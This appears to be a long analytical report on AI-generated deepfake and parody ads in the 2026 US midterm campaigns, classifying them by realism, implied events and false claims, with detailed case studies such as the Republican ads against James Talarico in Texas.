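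Lisa Ristau, another agent, told the magazine that AI was already hurting her business, and she decided to close her agency that December. Campaigns & Elections' *A Voice Talent Agency Shut Down. Its Owner Says AI Bears Blame* reports that she blamed the closure partly on AI and partly on falling pay and long-delayed payments.

The effect on film crews is harder to measure. FP1 hired no actors or set builders for "Name That Nancy", but the super PAC might never have paid for a weeklong shoot. In that case, the ad would not have been made without AI, and no one lost work. But when a campaign would otherwise have hired a crew, that crew does lose work. Zohran Mamdani criticized Cuomo's ad for this, and Pearcey said she didn't want to put her production staff or voice artists out of work.

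Consultants as a group seem less worried. The AAPC Foundation's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) describes AI as "not a job threat but a force multiplier", and only about 15 percent of respondents in 2026 ranked job losses among their top three concerns. Most of those respondents own or help run their firms, so they may save money when others lose work. But one Democratic consultant worried that AI was taking over the routine tasks from which junior staff learn the business.

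### Why consultants refuse some uses

Deception was the main objection among respondents to the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) survey, with more than 60 percent putting misleading deepfakes among their top three concerns. Their views on whether a practice was ethical depended heavily on whether the ad disclosed its use of AI. For example, 48 percent thought it ethical to use realistic AI audio of a candidate reading a quotation that had appeared only in print if the ad disclosed the AI, but only 14 percent thought so if it didn't. Disclosure made much less difference for fictional voters presented as "typical supporters", which 69 percent considered unethical even when disclosed.

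FP1 has set a similar limit for itself. To show clients what the tools could do, it published AI-generated testimonials for Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, including one from a woman holding an alligator in a swamp. Wisecup said the firm "would never run" such an ad in a real campaign.

Others reject simulations of opponents even when the quotation is accurate. Nicolas Magalhaes of SBDigital said that campaigns had always clipped and remixed what people said, but that the people in those clips had at least spoken the words. Some consultants disagree, and one Republican told the AAPC that AI dramatisations were ethically no different from using actors. According to Jackson (2026), the researcher Scott Brennen also argues for treating AI, Photoshop and actors alike, but because he wants lawmakers to judge the deception regardless of how someone produced it. By that test, a realistic copy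 of a senator's face and voice may be harmful even if an actor who is obviously playing the senator is not.

### The AI companies' rules

Software may block an ad-maker from cloning an opponent, but restrictions vary by company. Not every company shared OpenAI's 2024 ban on images of candidates. NPR (2024) tested X's image generator that August and obtained pictures that appeared to show Trump and Kamala Harris holding firearms. *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (Huo, 2024) described research in which popular cloning tools let users impersonate political leaders despite measures meant to stop them.

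Those tests predate Veo 3 and Sora 2, so they can't show how well companies enforced their rules in 2026. Some of the companies' election work that year was meant to make chatbots more accurate, which does not prevent deepfakes of politicians. OpenAI, for instance, planned to add authoritative sources on how to vote, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter by the technology policy specialist Katie Harbath.

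The ads show that campaigns could make realistic likenesses of politicians with AI, but rarely show which tool they used. The label on the Schumer video, for example, read only "AI GENERATED". The video's makers could have evaded a company's ban, used a product that allowed political likenesses, or run an openly available model on their own computers, where no company would have seen the request.

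## From obvious parody to realistic deepfake

Campaigns used lifelike copies of their opponents for very different purposes. In April 2026, a Republican super PAC released an ad that cast Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, as a birthday guest who won't go home. In the ad, a realistic Brown stabs at a half-finished sheet cake and pockets a noisemaker, according to Shuham's *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (2026).

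Brown did none of this, so the ad is a deepfake. Brown's campaign complained of "false advertisements with fake images". The images were fake, but it is harder to identify a false claim in the ad. Few viewers would think they were watching a real party, and the ad's message, that Brown has been in politics too long, is an opinion.

### Three separate questions

Calling an ad a deepfake establishes that AI made the footage and that the event never happened. Whether the ad misleads anyone depends on three further questions:

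1. Does the footage look or sound real?
2. Does the ad imply that the event happened?
3. Is the claim that the ad conveys about the person false?

An obviously fake ad can still make a factual accusation. In Alabama's Republican runoff for lieutenant governor, Wes Allen ran an ad in which an AI-generated raccoon claimed to be the pet of his opponent, John Wahl. The raccoon accused Wahl of using a "fake ID to cheat in elections", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026).

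| Type of ad | Looks or sounds real? | Implies the event happened? | False claim about the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parody | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Dramatisation | Usually | Only the words or acts it re-enacts | No |
| Deceptive deepfake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slopaganda | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A parody stages a scene that its makers don't expect viewers to believe. It can look entirely real, as the Brown ad does, and the point it makes may be true, false or a matter of opinion.

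A dramatisation, such as the NRSC's Schumer video, acts out something the person really said or did. Someone who misses the label may still think Schumer said the line to a camera with that expression, and a politician's manner matters when the subject is a government shutdown.

The 2024 New Hampshire robocall was a deceptive deepfake because anyone who thought the voice was Biden's would wrongly believe that the president wanted Democrats to skip the primary.

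Slopaganda is content that people make and spread cheaply, in bulk and for a political purpose. It can be anything from an obvious parody to a realistic deepfake.

In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) instead classify content by whether its use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether it promotes or attacks someone. They found that creators in India mostly wanted to persuade people, and often made the AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks. American campaigns run similar risks, which gives them a reason to prefer obvious parody to realistic deepfakes.

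### How "slopaganda" acquired several meanings

In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) coined the title word from "propaganda" and "slop", a term for unwanted AI-generated content, to describe such content when people spread it to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They were mainly concerned that AI lets propagandists work faster, on a larger scale and with a different message for each audience. In Kaddaoui's *Slopaganda Turns Stereotypes into Content*, Klincewicz gives the example of a propaganda poster about Napoleon that changes depending on whether the viewer is Catholic or Orthodox and what they fear.

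In *Lego To Deepfakes* (The Conversation, April 2026), Alfano and Klincewicz discuss slopaganda in the war between the United States and Iran. They apply the word to any AI slop that serves as propaganda, including misleading deepfakes. Their examples include Iranian videos of Trump as a Lego figurine in league with Satan. They argue that nobody believes such a scene, but that the videos can still lead viewers to associate Trump with Satan.

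Other scholars draw the boundary differently. *Feed them slop* (2026), an article in the European Journal of Cultural Studies, contrasts slopaganda with deepfakes, which "lure viewers into mistaking AI-generated videos for reality". Bortoș (2026) emphasises volume in *Slopaganda*, arguing that a flood of low-effort content can exhaust people's attention without persuading them of anything in particular.

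Campaign coverage has used "slop" more loosely. Shuham notes that critics apply it to "various forms of synthetic political messaging". An AFP story, eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), uses it for "reality-bending deepfake ads", which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in *Feed them slop*.

If mass production is essential, the Brown ad doesn't qualify, because it is a single, carefully made commercial. A better example is the series of AI images of Democrats as monsters that Senator John Cornyn posted before the Texas primary. The images showed Beto O'Rourke as "Franken-Beto", powered by "California Mandates", and Colin Allred as a green-skinned witch stirring a "Bidenomics" cauldron, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Each picture is obviously fake and makes much the same point as the others, so any effect the series has comes from repetition.

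### Cornyn and Crockett dancing

Cornyn was also a target. In mid-January 2026, Ken Paxton, his challenger in the Republican primary, released the ad showing the senator dancing with Jasmine Crockett. The pair two-step in cowboy boots at a honky-tonk and later swing-dance in business clothes in the Senate. Real clips of Crockett describing a good working relationship with Cornyn run alongside the fake ones, according to the Dallas Observer's *AI Jasmine Crockett Two-Steps With John Cornyn in New Ken Paxton Attack*. The ad ends with an AI disclaimer.

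The ad is both a parody and a deepfake of Cornyn and Crockett. The Texas Tribune reported unnatural movements and faceless people in the background, and said the ad clearly looked like animation. Even a flawless version would not have implied that the two had danced in the Senate. Paxton based the joke on their own words, saying that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner" and that she had called him her "best partner" in the Senate.

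Crockett's campaign defended the work the two had done on opioids and fentanyl rather than denying the partnership, and said most voters appreciate bipartisanship. The dispute was about whether cooperation amounts to betrayal, as it would have been after an ordinary attack ad.

Cornyn's campaign also made AI videos. On January 21, it posted a more polished one that had no AI disclaimer and portrayed Wesley Hunt, a third Republican in the race, as a "show dog". Hunt told the Daily Caller News Foundation that most AI ads were "pretty entertaining" and encouraged Cornyn to use more AI because it "makes him look younger".

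A later Cornyn ad, a "Love Shack" parody, was about Paxton's alleged extramarital affair. Paxton's wife had accused him of adultery in a divorce petition, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad*. Viewers could tell at once that the song was a joke, but that didn't help them judge whether the accusation was true.

### Massie's "throuple"

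An ad from Kentucky's 4th congressional district is harder to classify. Representative Thomas Massie had broken with Trump over spending legislation, and Trump had endorsed Massie's primary challenger, Ed Gallrein. In early May 2026, about two weeks before the primary, the super PAC MAGA KY released the ad, in which Massie holds hands with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, two progressive House Democrats, and checks into a hotel with them.

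The ad imitates an exposé, with tabloid-style photos and fake security-camera footage, according to WKMS's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026). White text at the bottom of the screen identifies it as a "satirical ad" created by AI. The Daily Beast quotes the narrator as saying Massie was "caught in a throuple" and "cheating with the Squad on the America First movement". The Squad is a group of progressive House Democrats that includes both women.

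As a whole, the ad is a parody. The narrator uses the affair as a metaphor for disloyalty to Trump, and whether Massie was disloyal is a matter of opinion. But parts of the footage look realistic, and a real exposé might contain similar security-camera video. Someone who watches a few seconds of the hotel footage with the sound off will miss the metaphor. If that person concludes that Massie was having an affair, the ad has worked as a deceptive deepfake.

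Massie called the ad "disgusting and defamatory" (WUKY, *Massie blasts AI ad as 'disgusting and defamatory'*, 2026) and said its makers were "hoping the older generation won't realize it's an AI-generated lie", according to The Washington Times (2026). Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, who study ageing and deception at the University of Florida, told the paper that older adults face particular challenges with realistic AI footage. That makes the confusion Massie feared more plausible, but it is not evidence of what the super PAC intended. The disclaimer counts against an intention to deceive, though its small type weakens that evidence.

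Massie's supporters also used AI. Their ads showed Gallrein abandoning Trump in a foxhole, and an elephant with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). The foxhole scene is a parody that makes the same charge of disloyalty, this time against Gallrein. The elephant is harmless. Cartoonists have used elephants to represent the Republican Party since the nineteenth century, and an illustrator could have drawn this one.

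### Healey's cloned voice

On January 20, 2026, Massachusetts governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, launched her re-election campaign. The same day, Brian Shortsleeve, one of three Republicans running for governor, posted a fake Healey radio ad on Instagram. In the ad, a clone of Healey's voice announces the campaign and says the state has "one of the highest electricity rates in the nation" because of fees she imposed for her climate agenda. The caption said one of her ads might sound like this "if she was honest", according to WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape* (2026). The ad had no AI disclaimer, though Shortsleeve's campaign confirmed using AI.

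Journalists disagreed about how real the voice sounded. NHPR's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026) describes only an "almost imperceptible robotic tinge". Deehan (2026), in *AI-generated attack ads are already slopping up Mass. races*, called it "pretty obviously artificial". People were more likely to mistake the ad for a genuine Healey ad because they had reason to expect one that day.

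Shortsleeve's spokesperson, Holly Robichaud, called the ad a parody but said there was "nothing funny or fake about its substance". The figures on electricity and jobs may well be accurate, and voters can check them. But the ad also has Healey taking the blame for the state's problems, which she had not done. That makes it different from Bill Spadea's ad in New Jersey, which dramatised Jack Ciattarelli's own words.

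The Healey ad is a parody, but without its caption, little except the implausibility of the confession would distinguish it from a deceptive deepfake.

### Obama's pat and Crockett's crowd

The deepfake from the race for governor of Maine combines an obvious caricature with a plausible scene. Few people would think the Republican candidate had posed with the heap of money, a cartoonist's symbol for greed. But Barack Obama's friendly pat could easily have happened, since politicians of both parties meet former presidents.

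The money makes the whole scene look like a parody. If someone cropped the picture to show only the pat, a Republican voter might reasonably conclude that the two were friends. Whether that conclusion would be false depends on the candidate's real relationship with Obama.

Democrats made fewer of these ads, but theirs raise the same questions. In December 2025, Crockett posted a cartoon in which she appears as a baby and accuses a baby Trump of rigging Texas elections. It came from Diaper Diplomacy, a YouTube channel that often uses AI to turn public figures into children, and was labeled there as altered or synthetic. The accusation is serious, but nobody would mistake the scene for a real event.

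Crockett's ad of February 8, 2026, "Texans don't back down. We rise", is a less certain case of AI use. It ends with her surrounded by dozens of people. The Texas Tribune found blurred faces and outlines in the crowd, and Google's Gemini identified the image as made with Google's AI, but the newspaper couldn't be certain. Crockett's campaign said the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" but didn't address whether AI was involved.

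If AI did make the crowd, this flattering picture is arguably more deceptive than Paxton's attack, because it has no joke to alert viewers and it suggests that these people turned out for Crockett. A more generous reading is that the picture, like a film poster, conveys only that she has supporters, which is true.

Self-promotion can also be openly fictional. During the Los Angeles mayoral race, a viral AI video portrayed candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman. Fans made many of the Pratt videos, and he shared them, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026).

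### Is this just satire in a new medium?

Sponsors often answer criticism by calling an ad a parody, as Dan Patrick's campaign did over fake videos of Vikki Goodwin, his opponent for lieutenant governor of Texas. The ethical argument for this defense assumes that satirists have always exaggerated and put invented words in politicians' mouths, that AI parody does the same with newer tools, that viewers know the scene is fiction and so aren't deceived, and that the point behind the joke is true or at least a fair opinion. If all four assumptions hold, an AI parody is no worse than a newspaper cartoon.

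In Jackson's *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, describes AI parodies as part of a centuries-old practice. This appeal to tradition is sound even for candidates, who, unlike most satirists, stand to take their target's job. Candidates have long mocked each other in their ads, and a principle that ruled this out would condemn a good deal of normal campaigning.

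Viewers can see that a cartoon is a drawing and that most impressionists are not the people they imitate, but AI footage looks like a recording, and people treat recordings as evidence that something happened. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, ran a parody of her opponent, Angelia Orr, with clothing and a setting that closely resembled those in a newspaper interview Orr had given four years earlier. The ad also included fake versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, and the narrator called it a parody at the very end, but a hand-drawn caricature could not have passed for the interview.

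Brennen says realism may be new, along with scale and speed, but calls it a "weird sort of concept" for videos that are obviously fake. The hesitation is justified, because realism matters when viewers might believe the event happened. That makes it a good objection to the security-camera footage of Massie but not to Brown's birthday cake.

Some people object to simulations even when nobody believes them. Nicolas Magalhaes of SBDigital worries about "losing the credibility of your own voice", according to Campaigns & Elections. If rivals can make a convincing Healey say anything, people trust a real recording of her less, even if they understood the joke.

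Voters seem to share some of this discomfort. In an AAPC Foundation survey that eNCA cites, 73 percent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to generate images or video in an ad, and 95 percent said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But respondents may have been thinking of deception when they answered, so the survey doesn't show how many would object to an obvious parody.

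Whether viewers know the scene is fiction depends on how they come across it. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that many people mistake parody for real content because they scroll quickly and miss the clues. Vian Bakir, a professor of political communication at Bangor University, warned that labels easily disappear when people share videos. Anyone could repost Shortsleeve's audio without the caption. A shortened copy of Paxton's ad could also lose its disclaimer, but the dancing would still look absurd.

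No satirist can prevent every misunderstanding, but sponsors choose whether to put the joke in the footage or in a caption that can get lost. They can also use a large label, which would ruin a deception but do little harm to a parody. Megan Sullivan of GtP Media thought the small "AI GENERATED" notice in the corner of the Schumer video was not enough, and that its makers would have abandoned the video if they had been required to label it properly.

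The underlying point of some ads is false, and the damage from those ads can last. Klincewicz and colleagues argue that a correction doesn't erase false information from memory, and that what remains can affect how people interpret later news. A voter who learned that the hotel scene was fake might still connect Massie with an affair. By contrast, if people remember from Paxton's ad that Cornyn worked with Democrats, they remember something true.

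A rumour or a misleading edit can also leave a lasting false impression, so the objection supports Brennen's view that the deception matters more than the tool. The objection also depends on how strong an impression the ad made initially, and *Slopaganda* appeared before any of these ads, so it provides no evidence of that.

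## The ads against James Talarico in Texas

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was a state representative, a former public school teacher and a Presbyterian seminarian who had spent years explaining his views on race, gender and God in posts, speeches and podcasts. After he won the Democratic primary on March 3, 2026, Republican sponsors used this material to make a series of deepfakes. Most were based on something he had really written or said, so readers can check what the sponsors kept, cut and invented.

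### A "dramatic reading" of old posts

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) released the first of these ads online on March 11, while Ken Paxton and Senator John Cornyn were still competing for the Republican nomination. For most of its 85 seconds, a lifelike Talarico in a blazer and open-collared shirt looks into the camera and reads old posts aloud. Dale wrote in the CNN report *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that no earlier NRSC deepfake had shown a candidate talking so realistically for so long. The committee called it a digital ad and announced no television purchase.

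The NRSC also published a transcript, which makes it easy to distinguish Talarico's posts from the committee's additions. The fake Talarico reads from five posts. Four date from 2021 and deal with white extremists, pronouns on his office's business cards, and his belief that God is nonbinary. In the fifth, from 2013, Talarico recalls attending a Planned Parenthood march as a teenager. Between posts, the fake Talarico praises them with comments such as "So true, so true" and "Oh I love this one too!" Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico ever made these comments.

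The committee also rearranged the posts. Talarico called "radicalized white men" the greatest domestic terrorist threat after three mass shootings that had targeted Black, Latino and Asian Americans. His next post linked to coverage of a Homeland Security report from Trump's first term that found white supremacists were the deadliest such threat, according to The Texas Tribune. In the same thread, he wrote that as a white man he was "susceptible to the same radicalization". The ad leaves out the shootings and puts the lines about business cards and a nonbinary God between his two statements about radicalization. Viewers may well have lost track of what "the same radicalization" means by the time the fake Talarico mentions it.

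A second voice echoes phrases such as "white men." Max Flugrath, a Democratic strategist, points out in The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* that the text of the posts covers Talarico's mouth and that a scream from a TikTok meme follows the last post. Flugrath thinks the NRSC used these effects to make an ordinary former teacher seem strange.

The ad shows an AI disclaimer for almost its whole length, but it is hard to see. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in small type in the bottom right corner for about three seconds. They then become smaller and fainter for more than a minute while the fake Talarico speaks, and the original, darker version returns for the last five seconds.

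### Is it deceptive to show people speaking words they only wrote?

A person familiar with the NRSC's thinking told Dale that these were Talarico's real words and that "all we have done is visualize them". Much of this defense is sound. Talarico chose the words and published them under his own name. Campaigns have long had narrators read an opponent's statements. The narrator of this ad also calls it a "dramatic reading" at the start and at the end.

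But the defense doesn't cover the invented comments, and the same person said nothing about those. The line "So true, so true" makes it seem that Talarico still delights in these posts. He had told The New York Times after the primary that he stood by the principles behind his old statements but "probably would have said them differently". The ad therefore misrepresents his attitude, even though the posts are real.

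Whether the ad is deceptive would be a closer call without those comments. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, still objected that seeing a candidate read the posts "lands differently" and that people could reasonably call it deceptive. A written post has no voice or facial expression, so anyone who turns it into footage has to make them up, and the NRSC made Talarico look proud. Viewers who take the ad for a recording will think that pride is his, whereas they would know that a narrator's sneering tone was the narrator's own.

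Whether the performance deceives people therefore depends on whether they know it is fake. Farid told Dale that the face and voice were "very good" and that, apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture, the video was "hyper-realistic". He didn't think most people would immediately realise it was fake. He missed the disclaimer on first viewing, which is strong evidence that ordinary viewers would miss it too. In Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, Robert Weissman called the disclaimer "all but invisible" and closer to an admission of wrongdoing than to transparency.

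Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was more positive about the disclaimer. She saw it as a sign that campaigns were starting to use AI openly, perhaps because hiding it had backfired. Viewers can probably tell from the echo and the scream that someone hostile edited the video, but they could still assume that Talarico really sat down and read the posts, because campaigns often add sound effects to genuine footage of their opponents.

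I think a campaign can honestly show people speaking their own written words, as long as it adds nothing and uses a label nobody could miss. The NRSC's ad added to the written words and lacked such a label.

### The Citizens for Sanity ads

More deepfakes appeared after Paxton beat Cornyn in the May 26 runoff. On June 9, Citizens for Sanity announced a six-figure purchase of Texas airtime for its parody of "My Favorite Things", FiftyPlusOne reports. The purchase included television, according to The Advocate's *Republicans run bizarre AI deepfake ad showing James Talarico singing about trans kids*. Common Dreams describes the sponsor as a Trump-aligned "dark money" group, meaning one that doesn't reveal its donors.

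"Six figures" could mean anything from $100,000 to just under $1 million, and the claim came from the group itself. Even the top of that range is small beside the nearly $29 million that Talarico's campaign had spent on ads by the end of the summer. The group may have expected press coverage to bring the ads a larger audience. Egan and Stein (2026) write in *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* that the group "proudly leaked" the size of the purchase. By June 20, the Washington Examiner was describing the Texas race as the highest-profile example of AI use in the midterms.

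The 15-second parody was one of six AI-generated ads the group posted over several days. Together they had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22, according to figures Tuquero took from Meta's ad library. An impression is counted each time an ad appears on a screen, so fewer than 1.4 million people saw them. Tuquero describes several of the ads in detail but mentions no AI disclaimer on any of them.

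In the song, Talarico's favorite things include "changing the gender of all your offspring". The group based the parody on a 2023 podcast in which the host asked Talarico to name something he loved besides family and friends. He chose the transgender children who had just come to the state Capitol "to advocate for their humanity". The parody turns his admiration for those children into a wish to change other children's gender. In an interview on June 8, the day before the group announced its purchase, Talarico had said that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

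Another ad shows Talarico at a border fence, rolling out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome" while tattooed men with guns cheer. Talarico had said that the border should have a "giant welcome mat out front", but he ended the sentence with "and a lock on the door". In the January debate that PolitiFact quotes, he added that the country could "keep out people who mean to do us harm".

Removing the mention of the lock from the quotation didn't require AI, and a Paxton ad had already made the same cut in May. Another Paxton ad used a genuine clip of Talarico saying "I love the trans children" but left out the question he was answering, according to the Dallas Observer. Both ads misled people with his real words. Citizens for Sanity used AI to add the armed men, who made the shortened quotation look like an invitation to criminals.

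Two of the other ads rely more on mockery. One shows Talarico as a disheveled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary", while a woman hurries three children past. In the other, two women discuss a new language called "Talarico", which is ordinary satire of a phrase he had used when talking about reproductive issues, "neighbors with a uterus".

By September, a different conservative organisation had made an AI-generated ad called "Daisy", which portrayed Talarico as a doctor performing gender transition surgery on children, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026). Talarico has never been a surgeon, and the ad attributed to him the opposite of his stated position.

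Some attacks were unpaid posts. On June 9, Texas governor Greg Abbott posted a picture that appeared to show Talarico as a woman. Google's Gemini identified most or all of the picture as edited or generated by Google's AI.

### Paxton's "King James" ad

Paxton's campaign released its own deepfake, "King James", in early September, when polls showed Talarico slightly ahead or the race roughly tied. In the ad, an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon, as Rogelberg describes, and delivers a monologue about God and gender. The AI disclaimer doesn't appear until 20 seconds in. Paxton appears in the ad to approve the message.

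Neither Rogelberg nor The Advocate gives the ad's cost or audience. The super PAC MAGA Inc. was planning to spend at least $5 million attacking Talarico, but it isn't clear whether any of that went to AI-generated ads.

The monologue draws on at least three real statements, all from 2021.

| In the ad | What Talarico had said |
|---|---|
| "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" | He told the Texas House that "God is nonbinary" while opposing a bill on transgender students in school sports. He later explained that he meant God is beyond gender. |
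| God creates "six genders" | He told a House committee that science recognises six biological sexes, and listed chromosomal variations. |
| He is "a Christian who hates Christianity" | He said this on a podcast and explained that he kept returning to the faith because of Jesus' radical teachings. |

The second line is the clearest distortion. Talarico asked how a bill that assumed two sexes would affect intersex children, whose physical traits don't fit either category. Paxton's campaign replaced "sexes" with "genders", which turned a point about chromosomes into one about identity, and added the claim that God created all six.

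Pat Gray, a conservative host, defended the ad in Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), saying that Talarico had said everything in it, "Just not right after each other". Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that the campaign also changed some of his wording, so Gray's defense is too generous. FactCheck.org's *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* (Gore, 2026) found that the ad repeated several real statements but left out the context of some. The Advocate's phrase "literally fake" is accurate about the footage but could lead readers to think that Talarico had never said anything similar.

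The crayon makes the scene look like a joke, but viewers can't tell which words are Talarico's and which the campaign wrote. For example, The Advocate doesn't trace the ad's description of Jesus as a "radical feminist" to any particular remark.

Paxton had less reason than the NRSC to fabricate a performance, because Talarico had spoken all three of these statements aloud, whereas the NRSC had used written posts. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Republican National Committee's research arm had circulated the podcast audio in June. Kreps told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to use the quotations without the fake, which risked making him a target of the wider backlash against AI. The Advocate asked Paxton's campaign why it hadn't used authentic video, but the campaign didn't reply.

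### How Talarico responded

Talarico's campaign first responded to the NRSC's video by accusing Republicans of using "stale attacks to mislead Texans" and didn't mention AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). In a later statement to Dale, spokesperson JT Ennis complained of deepfakes.

When Republicans posted a genuine clip of Talarico comparing Christ to a deported immigrant, he reposted it with the words "I approve this message". Flugrath says Talarico's post outperformed theirs sixfold. But Talarico called some of his other old statements intentionally provocative and at times cringeworthy, according to the Miami Herald (2026). He also accused Republicans of using them to distract from Paxton's legal and ethical troubles.

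Talarico had never sung the song. Egan and Stein explain that his campaign would bring the parody more attention if it condemned it or threatened legal action, but would risk some voters believing it if it ignored it. The campaign did criticise the Citizens for Sanity ads when Tuquero asked about them. In a statement on June 17, Ennis accused Paxton and "special interests in DC" of "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI".

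Talarico responded with a television ad that was running by October 2. In it, he walks through a dim warehouse full of screens playing the AI-generated attacks. He denies that he belongs to the Chinese Communist Party or supports "sex change surgeries for kids", according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). Because the ad replays AI-made footage, it arguably meets the Wesleyan Media Project's definition of an AI-generated ad, even though Talarico made it to complain about such ads.

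On October 12, Talarico posted an attack on Paxton over data centers, with a note saying that humans, not AI, had made it. The topic let him link his complaint about the fakes to a local argument about land, water and electricity bills.

Talarico also said he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation "because they are misleading". Rogelberg reports the remark but doesn't name a bill, so it is unclear what Talarico had proposed or how far it got. His campaign did not announce a lawsuit or a formal complaint in any of its replies. Texas law restricts political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, and the NRSC, Citizens for Sanity and Paxton had all released their ads before that period began.

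### Fact-checkers, newsrooms and platforms

Fact-checkers had to establish both that the videos were fake and that the quotations were real, because viewers who learned only that AI had made the footage might wrongly assume the quotations were fake too. In the same week as the NRSC's ad, The Texas Tribune published a guide that gave the original wording and context of each quotation. For some, such as "God is nonbinary", it also included Talarico's later explanation. Tuquero took a similar approach to the June ads, and so did Gore in September.

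These checks came after the ads, and press coverage gave the sponsors free publicity. Dale observed that the NRSC saw little downside in deepfakes because even outraged coverage brought its message more attention. The Advocate, for example, condemned "King James" in an article that ended by inviting readers to watch an embedded copy of the ad.

Meta and X labeled some AI-generated content but had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Most of the Citizens for Sanity ads were still on the group's X profile on June 22.

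### The result

*How Texas turned against Ken Paxton* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Talarico won the seat on November 3 by 55.1 percent to 43 percent. He won by about 12 points, or 1.2 million votes, in a state that Trump had carried by 13.7 points two years earlier. No Democrat had won a Senate election in Texas since 1988.

Paxton lost despite the attacks, but the result can't show how many votes they moved. He had other problems, including a 2023 impeachment by the Republican-controlled Texas House, which ended in acquittal in the state Senate. Republican leaders had warned that nominating him could cost them the seat (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). Talarico won easily, receiving more early votes than Paxton received in total, according to ABC News' *Talarico’s early vote alone surpassed Paxton’s total in Texas Senate race* (2026).

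## Fabricated and edited ads in Michigan, Georgia, New York and North Carolina

Sponsors in Michigan, Georgia and New York fabricated more than Talarico's opponents had. Their ads were often not based on any recording, so a candidate who wanted to rebut one had no original to compare it with.

### Generating a scene and editing a recording

Sponsors can use AI to fake footage of a real person in two ways. They can generate an entire scene, or they can edit a real photograph or recording to change a face, a few words or the background. Some ads combine the two, for example by animating a real photograph.

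An edit is usually harder to notice than a fully generated scene because the room, the clothes and the occasion are real, and viewers who remember the event have a reason to trust the altered version. In a generated scene, the software has to make every detail convincing, and the scene may still be too odd to believe.

An edit can also take longer to rebut. Suppose a senator tells a town hall that she won't cut pensions, and an ad's sponsor uses a clone of her voice to change "won't" to "will". Because the event was real, she has to confirm that she talked about pensions there and then explain that one word isn't hers, which sounds evasive even when it is true.

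An edited clip is easier to disprove than a generated scene once the original turns up, because anyone can play the two clips side by side. If an ad shows someone at a dinner they didn't attend, there is no original footage to compare it with.

Someone complained to Michigan's Bureau of Elections that a group called Michigan Values PAC had used AI in an ad about Bridget Brink, a former ambassador running for Congress. The ad included video of Brink's 2019 nomination hearing in the Senate. Michigan Advance ran the ad through two detection tools. One classified it as likely human-made, and the other detected no strong signs of AI. These results count against the complaint, but a tool could miss a small edit in otherwise genuine footage. Comparing the ad with the Senate's recording of the hearing would be a better test.

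Unaltered footage can also mislead. Before Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, outside groups ran television ads in which Barack Obama praised candidate Haley Stevens for her work on the car industry rescue. Michigan Public's *Fact check* (2026) points out that the clip was from 2018, but viewers could easily have taken it for an endorsement in the 2026 race.

### Michigan: the board game and the family photo

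Stevens lost that primary to Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive. By the start of October, a super PAC called Front Line Action had made an ad against El-Sayed with at least two AI-generated scenes, described in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). One is a family photo of El-Sayed with Hasan Piker, a left-wing podcaster and streamer, and four women wearing niqabs, veils that cover the face except for the eyes. In the other, El-Sayed plays a board game resembling Risk with his half-sister, Eman Abdelhadi, and Piker. The game's cards include "Death to America", "Celebrate 9/11" and "Do not Celebrate Thanksgiving".

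El-Sayed did campaign with Piker, who spoke at two of his events on April 7, 2026, according to Michigan Public's *How big of a tent do Democrats want?* (2026). Many Democrats were already uneasy about Piker, who had said that "America deserved 9/11" and that Hamas was "a thousand times better" than Israel. But El-Sayed said that month that the September 11 attacks were not justified.

El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, nevertheless called him "someone who believes America deserved 9/11". The German broadcaster DW rated that claim false because it attributed Piker's remarks to El-Sayed. The board game makes the same mistake and also exaggerates what Piker said, since his remark was not a call to celebrate the attacks. The game is harder to fact-check than Rogers's direct claim because Front Line Action put the accusation on a playing card and let viewers draw the conclusion.

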